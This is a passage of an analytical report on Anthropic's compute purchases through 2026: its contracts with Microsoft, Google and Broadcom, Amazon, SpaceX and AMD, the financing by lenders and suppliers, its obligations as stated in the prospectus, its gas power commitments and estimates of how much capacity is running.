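Construction looks slower than "throughout 2026" suggested. Only the first building at Lake Mariner, with 42 MW or about 4% of the four sites' total, has good outside evidence that it is running. A drone video from May 8 shows its cooling units operating. Epoch AI projected that the second building would bring the site to 210 MW by the end of October 2026, but Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from July, when crews were still installing that building's backup generators. TeraWulf had planned to power up the third building by the end of the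 year, which Epoch AI thought was about three months too optimistic.

TeraWulf agreed in July 2026 to sell its 50.1% share of the Abernathy project to a group led by Fluidstack, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. TeraWulf had invested about $450 million in the project, and its chief executive, Paul Prager, said the sale was a way to move money into sites the company owns and runs itself, according to w.media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus developed by TeraWulf*.

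Anthropic also did not say whether the $50 billion includes chips. If it does, the money would pay for about 1.3 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the four sites would use about $36 billion of it. If it covers only the buildings, it would pay for more than 4 GW at $12 billion per gigawatt.

### Microsoft and Nvidia: $30 billion and up to a gigawatt

On November 18, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and "to contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt" (Anthropic, 2025). The capacity would use Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which include the GB200, and their successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia and Anthropic would also work together to adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and to take Claude's needs into account in future chips. Microsoft's business customers would get wider access to Claude.

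At $10–12 billion per gigawatt-year:

- $30 billion ÷ $12 billion = 2.5 gigawatt-years
- $30 billion ÷ $10 billion = 3 gigawatt-years

The $30 billion would pay for a gigawatt for two and a half to three years, or half a gigawatt for five to six. A full additional gigawatt over five years would cost another $50–60 billion, so the additional capacity, which has no stated price, could be worth more than the $30 billion commitment. Because "up to" sets no minimum, the additional capacity is more like an option than a commitment. Microsoft also said Anthropic's commitment would "initially be up to one gigawatt", which could mean that the $30 billion pays for some of the same gigawatt.

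Anthropic's binding commitment to Microsoft is now higher. In the November 2026 version of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic puts its minimum spending with Microsoft at $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That averages $6.7 billion a year, enough for roughly 0.6 GW. The increase might mean that Anthropic has taken up part of the additional gigawatt.

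Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic owes the minimum "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can cancel the whole contract only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem, but it can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. That second right could matter, because Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the Nvidia capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

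Nvidia also promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, together as much as half of what Anthropic had agreed to spend on Azure. Critics call such deals circular, because suppliers are funding their own customers. Patel and colleagues see Nvidia's investments in AI labs as a substitute for price cuts, which would hurt its profit margins and frighten investors. But unlike a price cut, the investment gives Nvidia shares in Anthropic, which have since become far more valuable.

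### Where the three deals overlap

The 400,000 TPUs Anthropic arranged to get through Broadcom count toward the million in the Google agreement, but they need buildings like those Fluidstack is providing. At 1,670 watts each, they would draw about 670 MW of IT power, and the likely New York and Texas sites total 714 MW. The close match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the Google and Fluidstack announcements cover much of the same capacity.

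Adding up the power of the million TPUs, the four Fluidstack sites and Microsoft's full gigawatt gives about 3.6 GW. Counting the 400,000 chips only once brings that down to about 3 GW. (Even this mixes units, since Microsoft didn't say whether its gigawatt was IT or facility power.)

The dollar totals may also overlap. If the $50 billion includes chips, the Google and Fluidstack figures probably both include the $10 billion of racks in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Later deals may also draw on the $50 billion. Futurum's *Anthropic’s Gigawatt-Scale TPU Deal with Broadcom Creates a Structural Advantage* describes the American infrastructure for Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom as part of that commitment.

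### Why Anthropic uses several kinds of chip

By the end of November 2025 Anthropic had large agreements for Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Most AI developers find it easier to stay with Nvidia, whose software is the most mature.

Google attributes Anthropic's choice of TPUs to their price and Anthropic's previous experience with them. SemiAnalysis's estimates support the explanation about price. Patel and colleagues assume that training uses 30% of the peak speed of Nvidia's GB300, a newer version of the GB200. They think Anthropic can reach 40% on Ironwood, partly because it employs former Google engineers who know the chips well. Useful training computation would then cost Anthropic about 52% less than on the GB300. The saving would be about 36% if Anthropic reached only 30% of Ironwood's peak speed, and there would be no saving at 19%.

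Ibarra and colleagues later tested Ironwood on running a trained model. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, they estimated that a million tokens cost $0.181, compared with $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. The test used Qwen, an open Chinese model, so Anthropic's results with Claude could differ. The hourly costs also come from SemiAnalysis's own cost model. Nvidia did better in other comparisons. Its 72-chip GB300 system had about a 30% advantage per dollar at medium response times when it used separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, which the public TPU software couldn't yet do well.

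Supply may matter even more than price. No single company could easily deliver all the capacity Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company that can run its models on three kinds of chip can turn to another supplier when one is late.

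Anthropic can also bargain harder. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had used any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. Anthropic's threat is more credible, but it helps mainly with new contracts. Moving work off Azure now would not reduce the $44.9 billion minimum.

The last reason is that different chips suit different work. Trainium2, for example, offers good value for memory bandwidth, while TPU pods work well for jobs spread over thousands of closely linked chips. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips across its cloud providers. Forlini reports that the software now also covers AMD's processors and that Anthropic describes it as the product of years of significant investment.

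That software can only move a job to a chip if engineers have already written efficient code for that chip. Tuning Qwen for Ironwood took hundreds of engineering hours, according to Ibarra and colleagues, and much of the work was specific to the hardware. For example, Ironwood has a separate unit for moving data, and using it sped up the model for large transfers but slowed it down for small ones, so the engineers had to find the cutoff. Anthropic has to do such work for both training and inference, and repeat much of it when a new model or chip arrives.

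A 1% gain in efficiency on the 600,000 TPUs Anthropic rents is worth about $84 million a year. That pays for many hours of engineering work that would be hard to justify at a small company.

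## Contracts of 2026, how they are financed, and how much capacity is running

In early 2026, demand for Claude grew much faster than Anthropic could add chips. Anthropic (2026) reports that its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the demand surprised the company.

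Anthropic couldn't respond quickly because it buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to the prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its capacity in early 2026 therefore mostly reflected decisions from mid-2024 to early 2025, and the large orders of late 2025 came too late to help. In April, Anthropic admitted that consumer growth had hurt Claude's reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (Axios, 2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" on developers.

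Anthropic's quickest way to add capacity was to use an existing data center. In May it agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX site in Memphis, which gave it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. On the day of the agreement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for most paying subscribers.

### The main contracts

An asterisk marks figures that come only from journalists or analysts. The rest come from company announcements and filings.

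| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Chips | Power | Price | Term | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | April 6 | TPUs | "Multiple gigawatts"; 3.5 or 5 GW* | At least $121.3 billion to Google; $125.2 billion chip lease from Broadcom | Google to July 2033; chip lease five years | Google: only for a serious breach |
| Amazon | April 20 | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only for a serious breach |
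| SpaceX | May to October | Nvidia | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | July 22 | MI450 | Up to 2 GW | Undisclosed | Deliveries from first half of 2027 | Undisclosed |
| Nscale | | | | Part of about $85 billion* | | |

The two power figures for the Google and Broadcom agreement may cover different parts of it. Inter Capital reports that Broadcom will supply about 3.5 GW from 2027 to 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports 5 GW for the agreement with both companies. Google's minimum may also include some of the TPUs from the October 2025 deal.

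Amazon's 5 GW is a maximum, and the $110 billion committed over ten years pays for much less. Rental estimates for TPUs and Nvidia chips range from $7 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt-year. At those prices, the commitment would rent an average of 0.9 to 1.6 GW. Trainium may be cheaper, but probably not by enough for the money to cover 5 GW.

AMD's chips come in racks of 72, with 50% more memory than Nvidia's flagship Vera Rubin systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and use Claude to improve ROCm, the software customers need to run models on its chips.

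*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, of which $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The remaining $85 billion or so includes purchases from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has disclosed a seven-year contract worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

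SpaceX's contract has grown the most. The company's May filing put the price at $1.25 billion a month (Willison, 2026). According to Zinner, further deals made by October will raise it to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That $37 billion a year would rent more than 3 GW at ordinary Nvidia prices. Colossus 1 and 2 together probably have less than 2 GW of facility power, and Anthropic shares Colossus 2. Unless SpaceX is also supplying capacity elsewhere, Anthropic is paying at least 50% more than the usual rate.

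For the premium, Anthropic gets capacity quickly and the right to cancel. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December 2026 through June 2027. But SpaceX can cancel on the same terms, and it trains its own Grok models at Colossus 2.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic amended its prospectus several times before its shares began trading in November. The November 10 version lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

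The near-term figure of $70.7 billion is large even for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

Anthropic can cancel only some of these commitments. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, meaning it pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, and Sean puts their combined minimum at $276.2 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by a small news site, classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The tally comes to less than Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion, so the cancelable share of that total is uncertain.

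Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125–150 billion. The amount depends on prices, how much capacity is delivered and conditions for deploying it. Zinner notes that the October prospectus does not include this purchase in its table of commitments. If the November total also excludes it, the full figure is above $1 trillion.

Press totals differ mostly because they count different layers:

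| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn, October 26 | Cloud purchases, including the full SpaceX amount |
| $517 billion | The Information, September | Deals of the previous 11 months, compiled before the prospectus was public |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | $417 billion of commitments plus the conditional TPUs |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire, November 14 | Signed contracts at face value, including maximums |
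| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October 26 | The $475 billion plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

Kahn's higher figure matches the sum of $475 billion, the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease and the top of the conditional TPU range, so it probably includes money that Anthropic may never owe. The October prospectus left the total blank, so reporters had to add up the parts.

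Most of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations date from 2026. On December 31, 2025, it had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the filing. By June 30, 2026, the purchase commitments had risen to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion. Forlini therefore gives the wrong date for a widely read figure in stating that Anthropic signed $417 billion of compute deals on December 31, 2025.

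### Anthropic Direct and the Broadcom lease

Under a newer arrangement that the prospectus calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and houses them in dedicated data centers that partners such as Fluidstack run for it. The first one opened in 2026. Anthropic commits to the building early and to the chips later, so it can choose whichever chips are best when the building is ready. It also depends less on cloud companies that compete with it, but takes on more of the risk that a building will sit empty or chips will become outdated.

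Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because landlords and chip lessors pay for most of the construction and hardware.

The largest piece is the five-year lease of TPUs from Broadcom, with $125.2 billion of rent before interest. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of that, about a third, with notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic gives Broadcom a note in place of a quarterly rent payment, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter.

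The normal rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. For $1 billion of rent deferred for five years, that works out as:

- At 9%: $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ = $1.56 billion
- At 13%: $1 billion × 1.0325²⁰ = $1.90 billion

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. They are of limited use in a crisis because some defaults would make much of the remaining rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

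Outside lenders are paying for many of the chips. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says that Broadcom is supporting the equipment's residual value, up to the amount of the senior debt. In effect, Broadcom bears part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for too little to cover the debt.

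### Gas power for twenty years

Anthropic has also committed $3.4 billion to buy and install gas-fired generators with 1.7 GW of capacity, according to *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers* (Chang, 2026). That is about $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with roughly $38 billion for a gigawatt data center including its chips.

Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, and bears the full cost of fuel, with no cap. A developer can borrow against terms like these, which is why Global Data Center Hub thinks the power plants couldn't be built without them.

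The uncapped fuel cost matters less than the 20-year term. Running 1.7 GW all year produces about 15 million megawatt-hours, and a gas plant typically burns 7 to 10 million BTU for each one. If gas rose by $1 per million BTU, Anthropic would pay roughly $100–150 million more a year. The Broadcom chip lease lasts only five years, so Anthropic will still be paying for the power after replacing the chips three or four times, whether or not it still needs a data center there.

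On-site power may spare other customers some of the grid costs that Anthropic has pledged to cover, but it adds emissions. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. At 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, typical of an efficient gas plant, that is equivalent to about 9 GW running all year. The 1.7 GW of generators would emit about 6 million tons if they ran all year at the same rate. The group campaigns on data center pollution, and its estimate seems to assume that suppliers deliver most of the contracted capacity on time.

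### Too much compute, or too little?

The complaint that suppliers are funding their own customer now applies to Broadcom, Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft and Nvidia. The three have offered Anthropic up to $77 billion in further financing, of which $42 billion would come from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon releases its share as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, which ties the investment directly to Amazon's sales. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there is "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

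The $77 billion is about 9% of Anthropic's obligations, so most of the money will have to come from customers and other investors. It is more than a full year's payments, but Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Broadcom is the most exposed. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose its largest compute customer, the value of its notes and the money it has pledged to support the chips' resale value all at once.

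Kahn raises the related problem that Anthropic's costs are fixed while its customers can leave. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay suppliers in the year after September.

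OpenAI has made the opposite charge, calling Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep" in an April letter to investors, as GeekWire reported. OpenAI had an interest in the claim because it was promoting its own compute as an advantage, but Anthropic's accounts support it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. The company mainly blamed the $5.0 billion it spent on compute rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than the capacity in its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

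The shortage alone could explain the loss. Anthropic would have avoided the loss if the same short-term compute had cost 11% less, and the usual premium for short-term compute is probably bigger than that. SpaceX's original price of $1.25 billion a month suggests that it accounted for up to three-quarters of the $5.0 billion.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past and that demand has consistently exceeded supply. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the company's cautious buying in December 2025, arguing that a company with too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may be unable to pay for it. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, and if it buys only enough compute for that scenario, it should expect to run short about nine times out of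 ten.

That is a good answer to OpenAI, but Amodei gave it before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts. The $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. To keep these payments to that share, it would need revenue averaging $193 billion a year, nearly three times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic may consider even that slow growth, since its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone. It is also moving business customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, and its compute costs have fallen from 160% of revenue in 2025. Anthropic warns investors of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender, and declined to comment on it to Reuters.

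### How much is running

OpenAI's letter put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025 and forecast 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI had a reason to choose low numbers, but the 2025 figure is plausible. Anthropic was using about a million Trainium2 chips around the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's figure of 871 watts per chip, they would need 0.87 GW of IT power, or about 1.05 GW of facility power. That leaves 0.35 GW of the 1.4 GW for Google's and Nvidia's chips. The total also depends on whether it includes chips that run Claude for Amazon's and Google's cloud customers, as Epoch AI's count does.

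Anthropic's spending gives another check. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. At $7–12 billion per gigawatt-year:

- First quarter: $3.3 billion × 4 = $13.2 billion a year, or 1.1–1.9 GW
- Second quarter: $5.6 billion × 4 = $22.4 billion a year, or 1.9–3.2 GW

These ranges are rough because they depend on outside estimates of rental prices and the expense includes more than AI chips. Even so, Anthropic's capacity appears to have grown by more than half in three months, unless the higher price of SpaceX's chips accounts for much of the increase.

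The best-documented sites for late 2026 are Amazon's New Carlisle campus (1,037 MW of IT power), Colossus 1 (just over 300 MW) and the first Fluidstack building in New York (42 MW). Together they total about 1.4 GW, which is a minimum because Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, Azure, Google's data centers and other Amazon sites.

Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2026 could exceed OpenAI's forecast of 3 to 4 GW, which was made before the SpaceX deals. Amazon's April agreement was to bring nearly 1 GW online by then, and the 2025 Google deal well over 1 GW. Adding those and Colossus 1 to OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW for 2025 gives about 3.7 GW, before counting Colossus 2 or Azure. Late deliveries would lower the total.

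Anthropic has contracted for several times as much capacity as it has running. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the deals signed between October 2025 and September 2026 total 14.8 GW. An anonymous source says Anthropic had reserved another 1 to 2 GW earlier. Most of the TPUs from the April agreement and all of AMD's chips are due in 2027 or later.
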